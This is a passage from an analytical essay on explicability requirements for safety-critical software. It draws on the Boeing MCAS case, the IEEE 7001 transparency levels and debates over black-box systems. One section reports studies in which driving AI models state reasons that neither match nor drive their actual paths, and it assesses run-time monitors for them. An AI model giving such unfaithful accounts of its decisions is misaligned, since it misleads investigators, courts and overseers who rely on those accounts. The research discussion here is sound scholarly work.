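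Although the practitioners had ranked correctness highly, Obaidi and colleagues left it and suitability for the audience out of the ten properties because nobody can judge either from the wording alone. A requirement can therefore satisfy the whole list and still specify the wrong explanation. For example, a rule that the cockpit must display "angle of attack too high" within one second of each MCAS activation is clear, complete and easy to test, but on the Lion Air flight the message would have been false every time.

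Testing whether people have understood an explanation is harder than testing whether a message appeared. Bohlender and Köhl suggest checking what people can do after they receive the explanation, such as whether an engineer can find and fix the bug it describes. They warn that if the explanation contains the fix, the engineer may apply it without understanding the bug. A good test therefore includes a situation that the explanation did not spell out.

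### Systems that explain themselves

Software can also produce explanations at runtime. Leue and colleagues call a system self-explainable if it explains its own behaviour. In their running example, a smart coffee machine refuses an order, and a different system, a phone app, later tells the owner that the machine was being cleaned.

They list nine requirements that support explainability, including correctness and measurable benefit, which they want in its definition. The system should also be able to explain either a single event or its general behaviour, and it needs models of itself, its surroundings and its users to derive its explanations from.

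Several of these requirements come from earlier work on a framework called MAB-EX, which stands for monitor, analyse, build and explain. Applied to the original MCAS, the loop might run as follows:

1. **Monitor.** The software records the vane readings, the stabiliser's position and the pilots' use of the trim switches.
2. **Analyse.** It notices something that a person may need explained, such as a third nose-down push in a minute after the pilot reversed the first two.
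3. **Build.** It uses a model of MCAS to work out which input and which rule produced the push.
4. **Explain.** It puts the result into a suitable form and delivers it. A pilot gets a few words during the flight, and a maintenance engineer gets the readings afterwards.

The message to maintenance might have been the most valuable. A report that identified the left vane would have given the engineer who released the Lion Air aircraft for its last flight a much better chance of finding the fault.

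But the explanation can only be as good as the data behind it. If the loop reads only the vane that MCAS uses, it will report that MCAS pushed the nose down because the angle of attack was too high. That matches the software's logic, but the aircraft's actual angle of attack was not too high. Leue and colleagues think engineers can achieve fully correct models of a system, but concede that models of its surroundings always simplify, and in the MCAS case the problem lay in the surroundings.

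Software that reads both vanes can report that they disagree, but it can also respond to the disagreement by no longer pushing the nose down, as Boeing's redesign does. Self-explanation is more useful when a system cannot safely switch itself off. A driverless car in fast traffic has to keep driving after a sensor fails, and its passenger may need to know why it is slowing down.

Some projects make their systems explicable by keeping the logic simple. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 case studies from a workshop on autonomous systems. One is DAISY, a prototype that helps hospital staff decide which emergency patients to see first. It applies rules written by clinicians to a patient's vital signs, symptoms and other details, then suggests possible diagnoses and tests. Its developers chose this design so that clinicians could examine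 its reasoning, and a clinician makes the final judgement. Another case study covers automated driving research that aims to derive explanations for different audiences from digital twins (computer models that mirror a real system).

A third case study, of a robot arm for catching space debris, shows why any self-explaining system needs physical tests. The researchers wrote 20 requirements and deliberately introduced faults, which their monitoring software detected. But some requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware. An explanation that is correct in a simulator could likewise fail when a real vane breaks.

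### The IEEE transparency standard

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, has published the most detailed attempt to make transparency testable. It approved the standard, IEEE 7001-2021, in December 2021 and offers it free of charge (IEEE, 2021). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft standard and the thinking behind it.

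The draft covers any system that can make its own decisions in response to an input, whether it follows fixed rules or has learned from data. This would include the original MCAS. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in the system. The information must be honest (neither false nor deceptive), relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form meaningful to that person.

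The standard covers five stakeholder groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5. An assessor decides only whether a system demonstrably has the property required at a given level, and does not grade the quality of an explanation. Level 1 describes what a well-designed product of 2021 would usually have, and some higher levels required more than engineers then knew how to build.

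The scale for investigators is cumulative, so a system at level 4 also meets the levels below it. The table gives the draft's version for robots.

| Level | What investigators get | What it could mean for MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the situation around the system before and during the accident | The aircraft's speed, height and attitude |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the system's outputs | Vane readings, use of the trim switches and stabiliser commands |
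| 3 | The same log in an open or industry format, with the system's high-level decisions | An entry each time MCAS decides to push |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | "Left vane above threshold, five seconds since last pilot trim" |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | A replay that shows each reading beside the push it caused |

The Lion Air flight recorder captured most of what level 2 requires, but investigators could also have read directly from a level 4 log why the automatic commands kept returning.

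For certifiers, the lowest level requires documents, including at least a technical specification, that show how the manufacturer checked that the system was built correctly (verification) and that it was the right system to build (validation). At level 3 the manufacturer also provides a simulation of the system. Higher levels may require the source code, everything needed to repeat the tests and, for a learned system, details of where the training data came from. The simulation would probably have been the most useful to the FAA, since an official could have fed it a false vane reading and watched the stabiliser move.

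Lawyers and expert witnesses get information about the company. At level 1, the company has certified quality management. Level 2 adds an assessment of the system's ethical risks, level 3 a process for ethical governance, and level 4 complete audit trails for all of these. None of this shows what the software did on a particular day, so Winfield and colleagues expect expert witnesses to also use the information provided for the other groups. An audit trail could still help a court find out who approved the use of a single vane.

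Users get a manual at level 1 and an interactive simulation at level 2. At level 3, they can ask the system why it just did something, and at level 4 what it would do in some other situation. The original MCAS would have been at level 0 because it did not appear in the pilots' manuals. The public's levels begin with a requirement that a machine must not appear to be anything else, which has little relevance to stabiliser software.

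Engineers can use the scales to assess an existing product or to specify a new one. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the first use with a robot teddy bear that talks to children and recognises faces. An earlier study of the bear's ethical risks had found that it kept no log, which would have made accidents almost impossible to investigate. With a log added, the bear reaches level 2 for investigators.

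The second example is a cleaning robot for hospitals. Its fictional manufacturer chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for expert witnesses. It gives a reason for each choice and, for some groups, explains why a higher level is unnecessary. For instance, it decides against logging the robot's reasons because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Boeing could have made the same argument about MCAS. The example shows how a sensible-sounding argument can lead a manufacturer to omit the log entry that an investigator would most want.

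The standard's main weakness is that a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. An airliner function with a good data recorder could therefore comply even if no pilot knew the function existed. Winfield and colleagues warn that a claim of compliance alone would be misleading, and want manufacturers to state the level reached for each group. The standard also leaves the choice of levels to a risk assessment, which a manufacturer can get wrong.

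There is little evidence that manufacturers use the standard. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it and notes that it covers safety-critical systems. The IEEE Standards Association recommends it to designers and operators in *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. These sources show that organisations know about the standard, but not that anyone has built an aircraft, car or medical device to meet it.

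ISO (2022) adopted a related standard, IEEE 7000, on handling ethical concerns during design, as an international standard. Winfield and colleagues had hoped IEEE 7001 would lead to more precise versions for fields such as vehicles and healthcare. In August 2026, Leue and colleagues still found no universally applicable guide to building explainable systems.

### Requirements for a nose-down trim function

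Someone designing a function like MCAS today could combine these ideas by writing a requirement with a pass/fail test for each outside audience. The numbers below are illustrative.

For the regulator, the requirement might be:

> Before approval, the manufacturer must supply one document from which an engineer who did not work on the aircraft can predict how far the function will move the stabiliser after any single failure.

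To test the document, the regulator picks five of its engineers who have never seen the design and gives them an afternoon to read it. They predict the movement in twelve cases chosen by an independent specialist, who runs the same cases on the real software in a simulator. One case might be a vane that sticks at a high reading while the pilot trims for only a second at a time. The document passes if every prediction is within half a degree of the simulator's result, and the regulator repeats the test whenever the function changes. An engineer working from the requirements Boeing used for its failure analysis would have predicted a movement of at most 0.6 degrees, while the simulator would have shown 2.5 degrees at low speed.

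For courts and accident investigators:

> After any flight, an outside laboratory must be able to identify the sensor reading and the rule behind each stabiliser command, without the manufacturer's help.

To test the design, a specialist runs ten simulated flights, hides a different fault in each, and gives the laboratory the recorder, a description of the algorithm and an archived copy of the software. The laboratory has a week to correctly identify the reading and rule behind every command, and to reproduce the same commands by replaying the recorded readings through the software. The design fails if the laboratory makes a single mistake or if there is a file that only the manufacturer can open. The second condition would have ruled out the arrangement in the Key Largo case, where the plaintiffs needed a hacker to recover Tesla's data. A court may also want a one-page explanation that would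 let twelve people with no technical training say whether the aircraft would have dived if the vane had been working.

For pilots:

> When a false sensor reading makes the function push the nose down repeatedly, a crew with normal training must recognise the fault and stop it within one minute.

The test puts ordinary airline crews in a full flight simulator without warning them what is coming. The simulator produces every alarm that the false reading would cause, which Boeing's original tests did not. To pass, a crew must trim the aircraft and use the cutout switches within a minute of the first push, then say correctly whether it would be safe to turn the switches back on. This question follows Bohlender and Köhl's warning, because a pilot could memorise the two steps without understanding them. The crew that saved the aircraft on the earlier Lion Air flight would have failed, because it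 took 3 minutes and 40 seconds.

These three tests cover intelligibility but not accountability, which needs a requirement of its own:

> For every limit, threshold and assumption in the design, the manufacturer must name a person whose job is to justify it.

The regulator can choose ten values at random and write to the person named for each. The manufacturer passes if all ten reply within two weeks with a reason and the evidence for it. When a named person leaves, the company has to name a successor. For MCAS, the values might have included the four-second reaction time and the 2.5-degree limit. The level crossing with the unexplained twenty-second delay would fail this test.

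The pilots' test also raises the question of how many crews to use. If a fraction *m* of all crews would fail, the probability that *n* crews chosen at random all pass is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

If one crew in ten would fail, the probability that 29 crews in a row pass is 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. So if 29 crews do pass, the manufacturer can be roughly 95 percent confident that fewer than one in ten would fail. Showing the same for one in a hundred would take 299 passes in a row.

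Even that would not be enough for a function as dangerous as the original MCAS. Suppose the vane gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, and one crew in a hundred then loses the aircraft. That is one crash in ten million flight hours, a hundred times the certification limit for a catastrophic failure. To meet the limit through pilots' understanding alone, the manufacturer would have to show that no more than one crew in 10,000 fails, which would take about 30,000 successful simulator sessions. No manufacturer could realistically run that many, so the engineers would also have to make the false push rarer or weaker.

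## The argument for requiring explicability, and the objections

Engineers can write explicability requirements and test them, but a manufacturer could still ask why it should have to meet them. The case for requiring explicability rests on four premises:

1. People who did not build a safety-critical system have to approve it, judge it after an accident, or supervise it in use.
2. They cannot do this responsibly without understanding the system.
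3. To understand it they need an account of its logic, and test results alone do not give them one.
4. The people who built the system can give such an account truthfully and at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, outsiders have duties that they can meet only with the builders' help, and the builders can help without giving up much. It then seems reasonable to require the builders to help.

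The premises look strong for the original MCAS. The FAA had to approve it and misjudged it, partly because nobody had shown the agency's engineers the whole system. MCAS would have passed any test in which the angle-of-attack vanes worked. Indonesia's investigators explained its logic in about two pages. But most critics of explicability have machine learning in mind, so their objections have to be checked separately against software that consists of a few written rules.

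### Whether decisions or systems need explaining

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the demand for explanation should apply to decisions, not to the people or systems that make them. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. It would be odd to conclude from the first case that children must be able to explain everything they do, and Robbins thinks it is just as odd to conclude that all AI, including a program that plays the board game Go, must be explicable because some AI decisions can hurt people.

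Robbins's harder example is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He reports that it is right 93 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. He argues that if it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without the software, so banning it for being unexplained would lead to deaths. In a footnote he concedes that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software reports one. This is a large concession for safety-critical systems, because such reliance could leave the caller worse off. The Therac-25 operator gave a second overdose because she believed the machine's display.

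Robbins's test and a requirement of explicability mostly give the same answer for aircraft, because a command that moves the stabiliser can kill people. They differ on timing. When the FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017, MCAS had not yet made any of the decisions that would bring down Lion Air flight 610, so its officials could ask only about the rule that would produce those decisions. Robbins's approach therefore suits a court, which has a particular decision in front of it, much better than a regulator.

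Robbins also thinks that explicability exists to give people control over an algorithm's decisions, so that they can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule them. He therefore wants the explanation to go to the person using the algorithm. That works for a pilot, but an investigator arrives after the crash, when it is too late to overrule the command that caused it. Robbins considers explanations that help prevent a repeat, as when a driverless car swerves into a barrier. He thinks this purpose is too narrow to be the main one, because someone wrongly refused a loan may never learn that there is anything to investigate. In aviation, people usually do learn that something went wrong, and the investigators' main job is to prevent it from happening again.

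### The catch-22

Robbins's best-known objection is that machine learning is unnecessary wherever its explanations would be useful. An explanation is useful only if a person can check whether its reasons are acceptable. But if people already know which reasons are acceptable, engineers can write them into an ordinary program.

Suppose a model refuses a loan because the applicant is short and lives in a particular neighbourhood. The bank can see that these are bad reasons. If the model cites debt and income, which the bank recognises as good reasons, the bank could have programmed a rule about them in the first place. Robbins allows that a model might discover a new reason, such as a link between eye colour and a disease. Doctors would have to confirm the link before relying on it, and they could then put it in an ordinary program too.

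This works fairly well when software has to weigh a few known facts, but badly when the difficulty lies in recognising the facts. Everyone agrees that a pedestrian in the road is a reason to brake, but nobody has managed to write rules that reliably pick out a pedestrian from millions of pixel values on a wet night. If a car's software reports that it braked for a pedestrian on the left, an investigator can check this against the recording without being able to write the program that detected her. People may also know which reasons count without knowing how much weight each should get.

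The catch-22 does not apply to MCAS, because MCAS was already the ordinary automation that Robbins recommends. He regards such software as explicable by nature, since its code contains the reasons for what it does, and says it becomes opaque only when its makers choose not to reveal them. His argument therefore does not count against a requirement to explain MCAS and, if anything, supports it.

He is too optimistic about written rules, though. Boeing's chief project engineer approved the redesign of MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, and a decision to keep something from the public cannot explain why the engineer didn't know. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives an older example, the "expert systems" that programmers built from hand-written rules decades ago. The rules became so complicated that users could not follow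 them, and computer scientists had to find ways to explain them.

### Whether explicability adds anything to older duties

Other critics accept that people should understand these systems but see no need for a separate principle of explicability. If explicability matters only because it helps people avoid harm, respect autonomy and act justly, the duties to do those things already cover it. For example, a hospital's duty not to harm its patients already gives it a reason to avoid tools its doctors cannot check.

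*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, a 2023 paper about medicine, answers that the critics expect too much of a principle. The four traditional principles of medical ethics connected general moral theories, on which people disagree, to the practical demands of a clinic, and were never the most basic moral truths. A principle can qualify by making this connection, even if it also serves the other principles. Explicability does this by tying technical demands on the software to moral demands on the people who use it.

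The paper also considers a possible double standard. Doctors often cannot say how they reached a judgment either, so ordinary medicine, like AI, seems to violate a principle of explicability. The reply is that outsiders can explain a doctor's decision from its social surroundings, such as professional training and shared norms, and that an AI model has no comparable background. This reply has some merit, since the Indonesian investigators learned a good deal about the Lion Air first officer's choices from his training records without needing an account of his brain.

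Whether explicability is a principle of its own matters little to a regulator. An official needs to know how MCAS can fail, whether the duty to tell her comes from explicability or from the duty not to kill passengers. The distinction would matter if somebody could show that a system was extremely safe without understanding it, because if explicability is only a means to safety, there would then be no safety reason to demand it. The dispute therefore leads to a more practical one about whether anyone can establish safety that way.

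### Whether good results can replace an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors can often rely on software they can't explain, if it is accurate and well tested. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they were right to, because they had evidence that it worked. Where knowledge of causes is patchy, as in much of medicine, a plausible explanation may be a worse guide than a good trial.

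Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma reached a similar view in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They hold that people can be justified in trusting an algorithm's output if it comes from a reliable process, even if nobody can follow the steps. Their evidence of reliability includes test scores, how engineers checked the software, how it behaves when conditions change, its record in use and the judgment of experts. They add that a trustworthy result does not by itself justify a doctor in acting on it.

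The comparison with drugs has a numerical problem when it comes to aircraft. If a system fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is

e^(−*rT*)

To be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below *r* per hour, testers need about 3/*r* hours without a failure. For a side effect that kills one patient in a thousand, the same calculation gives about 3,000 patients, which a large trial can manage. The certification limit for a catastrophic failure in an airliner is about one in a billion flight hours, so testers would need about three billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to accumulate them.

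Simulators can run faster than aircraft, but they test only the faults that somebody thought to include. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out the alarms that a broken vane would set off. Results also depend on where the test cases come from. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a well-known example. A model trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in the records because hospitals treated asthmatics aggressively. More records of the same kind would have confirmed the pattern, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients in most danger.

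London could reply that a proper trial of the model in use would have exposed the mistake. It would have, but partly through harm to patients, whereas someone who could read the rule would have found the mistake before that harm occurred.

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, gives another answer to London, based on the difference between reliance and trust. People merely rely on an alarm clock and are disappointed if it fails, but they trust a person or an institution to take their interests into account and feel betrayed if it does not. For Cheon, a trustworthy system therefore has to be both competent and responsive to the people who depend on it. Since a machine cannot respond to anyone's interests, its designers, operators and inspectors have to, and they cannot do so unless they can see what a decision was based on.

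Cheon is writing about software that assesses people, for example for loans or parole, where fairness is a large part of what those people expect. The argument is weaker for aircraft passengers, who mostly expect the aircraft not to crash. It fits the aftermath of the Lion Air accident better, because pilots complained more that nobody had told them a component existed than that it had failed.

The appeal to results may also gradually lower the standard of explanation across a whole field. *Stop comparing spells*, an essay on quantitative medicine, distinguishes methods that people can break down into understandable steps from methods whose output emerges from the whole at once, as in a deep neural network. As the second kind spreads, researchers stop asking how a method works and settle for a demonstration that it does. Each generation of methods then makes the lower standard seem normal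 for the next.

Testing is still necessary. A quick simulation would have caught the algebra errors in Bergstra and Burgess's own sensor calculations. But for failures as rare as those certification rules cover, engineers cannot get the required confidence from test results alone, and have to reason from how the system works.

### Asking about the design

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll agrees that outsiders should understand these systems but thinks many of them ask for the wrong kind of explanation. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), he argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody built it for a purpose and decided it was good enough, and outsiders can always examine that decision. When a company says nobody can understand its software, Kroll suspects that the company has either chosen not to let people look or chosen an unsuitable tool, and he is willing to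 call the second malpractice.

Kroll wants outsiders to ask who set the system's requirements and how, which alternatives the designers considered and why they rejected them, and how anyone knows that the finished system meets its requirements. In safety-critical fields, manufacturers already collect some of these answers in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Kroll describes the reader of an assurance case as a sceptical expert. He also wants outsiders to measure what the system does in service, since designers' assumptions can be wrong or go out of date.

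Kroll is much less keen on explanations of individual outputs, which can become what he calls "just-so" stories that make a faulty system look sensible. A system will produce an explanation for a wrong answer as readily as for a right one, and people tend to believe machines.

*Transparency as design publicity* builds on Kroll's argument. It proposes explaining an algorithm's design so that the public can judge whether using it is justified, and presents this as one useful kind of transparency among several.

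For a regulator, Kroll's questions are probably better than a request for the code. An FAA official who asked why MCAS used one vane, and what Boeing had considered instead, could have found the danger without reading the code. One obvious alternative was the military tanker's version, which had at least two sensors. These questions would not have been enough for the Indonesian investigators, who needed to know about the five-second reset to explain why the nose went down 21 times. Kroll also assumes that the reasons behind a design always exist somewhere, but Bergstra and Burgess could only guess why Boeing had settled on a single vane. Similarly, nobody can now say why the barriers at the invented level crossing wait twenty seconds.

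So the third premise needs a small correction. Outsiders need more than test results, but they often need an account of the system's purpose, assumptions and limits rather than its step-by-step logic. The logic matters most to people who have to explain a particular event.

### Secrecy, cost and lost performance

Even if outsiders need an explanation, it might cost too much to produce. Beaudouin and colleagues are unusual in listing the costs. They name seven and argue that society should demand an explanation only when its benefits exceed the total.

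| Cost | How it could arise for a flight control function |
|---|---|
| Design work | Engineers have to build the explanation in, because software cannot account for itself afterwards unless they do. |
| Less accurate results | The manufacturer picks a simpler method that it can explain. |
| Logs | Somebody has to store the readings and commands from every flight. |
| Trade secrets | Competitors learn how the function works. |
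| Conflict with security or other aims | An attacker learns which false reading would set it off. |
| Less freedom later | Having given a reason once, the manufacturer has to stick to it. |
| Slower innovation | The product reaches the market later. |

Some of these burdens look more like benefits when the system is safety-critical. If Boeing had told the FAA that MCAS was safe because pilots would react in four seconds, the company would have found it harder to keep relying on that reason after its own test pilot took more than ten. Other burdens are small for simple software. Explaining MCAS would have taken a couple of pages and a few extra entries in a recorder the aircraft already carried.

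Logging can be a burden in other vehicles. Beaudouin and colleagues cite an estimate that a driverless car's recorder could hold only about the last three hours of driving. That is enough for investigating a crash, which investigators usually hear about at once, but not a fault that shows up as a slightly odd manoeuvre once a month. Long-term storage also creates a record of where people have been, so privacy law may require the operator to delete data that an engineer would like to keep.

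Trade secrecy is mainly an objection to publication, and explicability does not require publication. A regulator can read a confidential file. Toyota's opponents in court studied its source code in a secure room, and the new European liability rules require courts to protect secrets when they order disclosure. Beaudouin and colleagues expect authorities investigating an accident to get the source code, and note that it would explain little in most other situations. Secrecy is harder to maintain with pilots, since a manufacturer cannot tell thousands of them something and keep it secret. But pilots need to know the signs of a failure and how to stop it, and this information is seldom valuable to competitors.

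The objection that requiring explicability can reduce accuracy is harder to dismiss. Suppose an infusion pump can detect air with either a simple rule that misses one bubble in 1,000 or a learned detector that misses one in 5,000. If a regulator required the simple rule because it can be explained, patients would be exposed to 1,000 undetected bubbles in every million instead of 200.

Cheon's solution is to treat explicability as a duty that holds unless something weightier, such as medical accuracy, overrides it. This seems right but incomplete. Cheon adds that such a trade-off is legitimate only if the people affected accept it. That would be difficult to arrange for airline passengers, so in practice a regulator would have to decide for them.

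Engineers can sometimes avoid choosing between accuracy and explanation. If the pump stops whenever either detector reports air, it will miss no more than 200 bubbles, and nurses will still have a simple rule that explains many of the stops. However, there will be more false alarms. Beaudouin and colleagues also suggest that accuracy and explanation conflict largely because people designed most learning methods only for accuracy, so the conflict may shrink.

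### Whether learned driving systems give their real reasons

An explanation can also be easy to produce, clear and false. The best recent evidence comes from driving models that take in camera images, write one or more sentences of reasoning, and then output a path for the car to follow. A typical sentence might be "The car will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing", which seems to be exactly what an investigator would want in a log.

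Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several driving models on about 50,000 samples, leaving out different information each time. Removing the written reasoning barely changed how well the models planned, but removing the car's own recent movements and its route made their planning much worse. A model given neither camera images nor reasoning planned at least as well as one given everything. Song and colleagues suspect that the reasoning is a by-product of training rather than the source of the plan.

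But this experiment compares models that were trained differently, so it does not show what would happen if somebody changed the reasoning inside one finished model. Two studies made that kind of change. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, replaced the text that models produced in a driving simulator. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the text that models produced for recorded scenes from real roads. Both studies also checked whether the unedited reasoning matched the path.

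| Model | Did the path match the stated reasoning? | Did the path depend on what the reasoning said? |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | Mostly. Stated and actual changes of speed agreed 74 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the situation. | Hardly. Shuffling the words of a text that made the car slow down left the effect almost the same. |
| AutoVLA | Mostly. The path ended on the stated side, left or right, in 187 of 202 scenes. | Weakly. Deleting the text moved the path more than changing the decision stated in it. |
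| Alpamayo 1.5 | Often not. The path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes. | Partly. Text about a car ahead made it brake on an empty road. |

Nguyen and colleagues replaced all of ORION's reasoning with repetitions of the word "depicts", and this shortened the planned path by nearly twice as much as a real sentence that had made the car brake. Anyone who only compared ORION's statements with its driving would have rated it the most honest model in the study.

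Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from the chip company NVIDIA, has nearly the opposite problem. In the simulator, the inserted text about a car left it 20 metres behind its normal position after six seconds. Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of this effect as an upper limit, because the simulated images differed from the ones the model had trained on, which probably made it rely more on the text. On real scenes, Manalu and colleagues found that rewriting the decision moved the model's path about a fifth as far as blanking out the cameras did. The words therefore have some influence, but a stated "left" predicted which side the path would end on no better than chance.

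That figure may be somewhat unfair to the model. Manalu and colleagues judged left and right by where the path ended, and a car that edges left within its lane while the road bends right will end up on the right. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, compared Alpamayo 1.5's statements with the lanes on a map, which avoids this problem, and its statements came out better. They examined 150 by hand:

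- In 50 cases the reasoning was unreliable to begin with, usually because it described something that was not there, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane.
- In 26 of the other 100, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre.
- That left 74 cases, about half of the total, with sound reasoning and a matching path.

In Yu and colleagues' scenes, the reasoning was much more reliable for staying in a lane (61 of 75) than for changing lanes (16 of 42), when a driver would presumably be more interested in it. They chose the scenes for variety, so these are not rates for ordinary driving.

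Other work supports this. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites an experiment on an earlier Alpamayo model in which small changes to the image altered the car's actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, but left the stated reason unchanged. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some designs produce the text and the path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text. A practical reason for this is that writing out long reasoning takes too much time in traffic.

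Training may improve the reasoning a model gives for its actions. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves a model's driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. When they compared two versions of an Alpamayo model on 200 samples, further training often improved the driving even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model with a reward for reasoning that fitted the scene, was coherent and matched the action. Its score for such reasoning was 18 percent higher than with training for accurate paths alone, and 4 percent higher than with the best existing method. But as Foutter and colleagues point out, a model could pass every such check and still compute its action without using the reasoning.

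This is a serious problem for anyone using these sentences as evidence. The draft IEEE transparency standard called for higher-level logs for investigators to include the reasons behind a system's decisions. A log of Alpamayo's sentences would appear to meet that level, and a court might accept a false account of why a car hit someone.

Another option is to read the reasons directly from the network, but nobody has yet fully explained a large neural network this way. Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion internal numbers, too many for anyone to read through. A small network that only chose between two vanes might be easier to explain fully.

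For large learned controllers, the fourth premise is false at present if the account has to explain why the controller made a particular decision. Engineers can still truthfully describe the training data, the tests, the limits and the people responsible. That does not mean the makers of such controllers should be excused. Regulators, courts and operators would still have the same duties and still be unable to meet them fully. A regulator could refuse to approve the controller, which is roughly what Robbins recommends for any decision that needs an explanation, or look for a way to make the missing explanation matter less.

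### A simple monitor around a learned controller

Engineers often propose the second course, which is to let the learned controller run but add a separate, much simpler program called a run-time monitor. The monitor checks each command and takes over if the command would break a safety rule. Outsiders then need to understand only the monitor to know the worst the whole system can do.

Suppose a learned program drives a car and the monitor guards against hitting things ahead. At speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a deceleration *b*, the car needs this distance to stop:

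*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres a second (about 45 miles an hour), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, needs about 43 metres to stop. It covers 10 metres during the delay and 33.3 metres while braking. The monitor brakes whenever the next command would leave less room than this. A regulator can check the calculation with school physics, and a jury could follow it.

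The arrangement also makes testing more practical. If the learned program heads into danger at most once in 1,000 hours, testers can show this with 95 percent confidence in about 3,000 hours of driving without such an event. If the monitor fails at most once in 100,000 emergencies, they can show that with about 300,000 staged emergencies without a failure, mostly in simulation. Together the two figures give at most one collision in 100 million hours, which would take about 300 million hours of driving to show directly.

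But the multiplication is valid only if the two programs fail independently. If both rely on the same camera, glare could make the driving program steer towards a lorry and also hide the lorry from the monitor. The monitor's rule is simple, but its measurement of the gap may come from another learned program that nobody can explain.

A simple rule also cannot prevent every danger. If a child steps out 30 metres ahead, the monitor will brake at once and the car will still hit her at about 13 metres a second. Braking can also be dangerous, for example on a motorway with a lorry close behind, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a related device called a safety cage, which raises an alert when the input looks unlike the network's training data and switches to a procedure that does not use machine learning. The switch is safe only if an adequate procedure of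 this kind exists.

Yu and colleagues tested a different kind of monitor, which compares the car's stated reasoning with its path. In the 100 cases with reliable reasoning, 26 paths did not match the reasoning, including 7 of the 9 unsafe paths. Even a monitor that judged every match correctly would therefore have missed 2 unsafe paths and flagged 19 safe ones. It also relies on another AI model to judge the match, so it lacks the simplicity that makes a monitor attractive.

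A monitor leaves the learned controller unexplained. After a near miss, investigators could say why the monitor braked, but not why the controller had been heading for the obstacle. They would not know whether the controller might behave just as oddly in a situation for which the monitor has no rule. The monitor also would not help a court decide whether better training would have prevented an accident.

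The monitor also needs an explanation, as the original MCAS shows. MCAS was a short, simple rule that a regulator could have understood quickly, and it could act against the pilot. Because it relied on a single angle-of-attack vane, it did so when the pilot was flying correctly.
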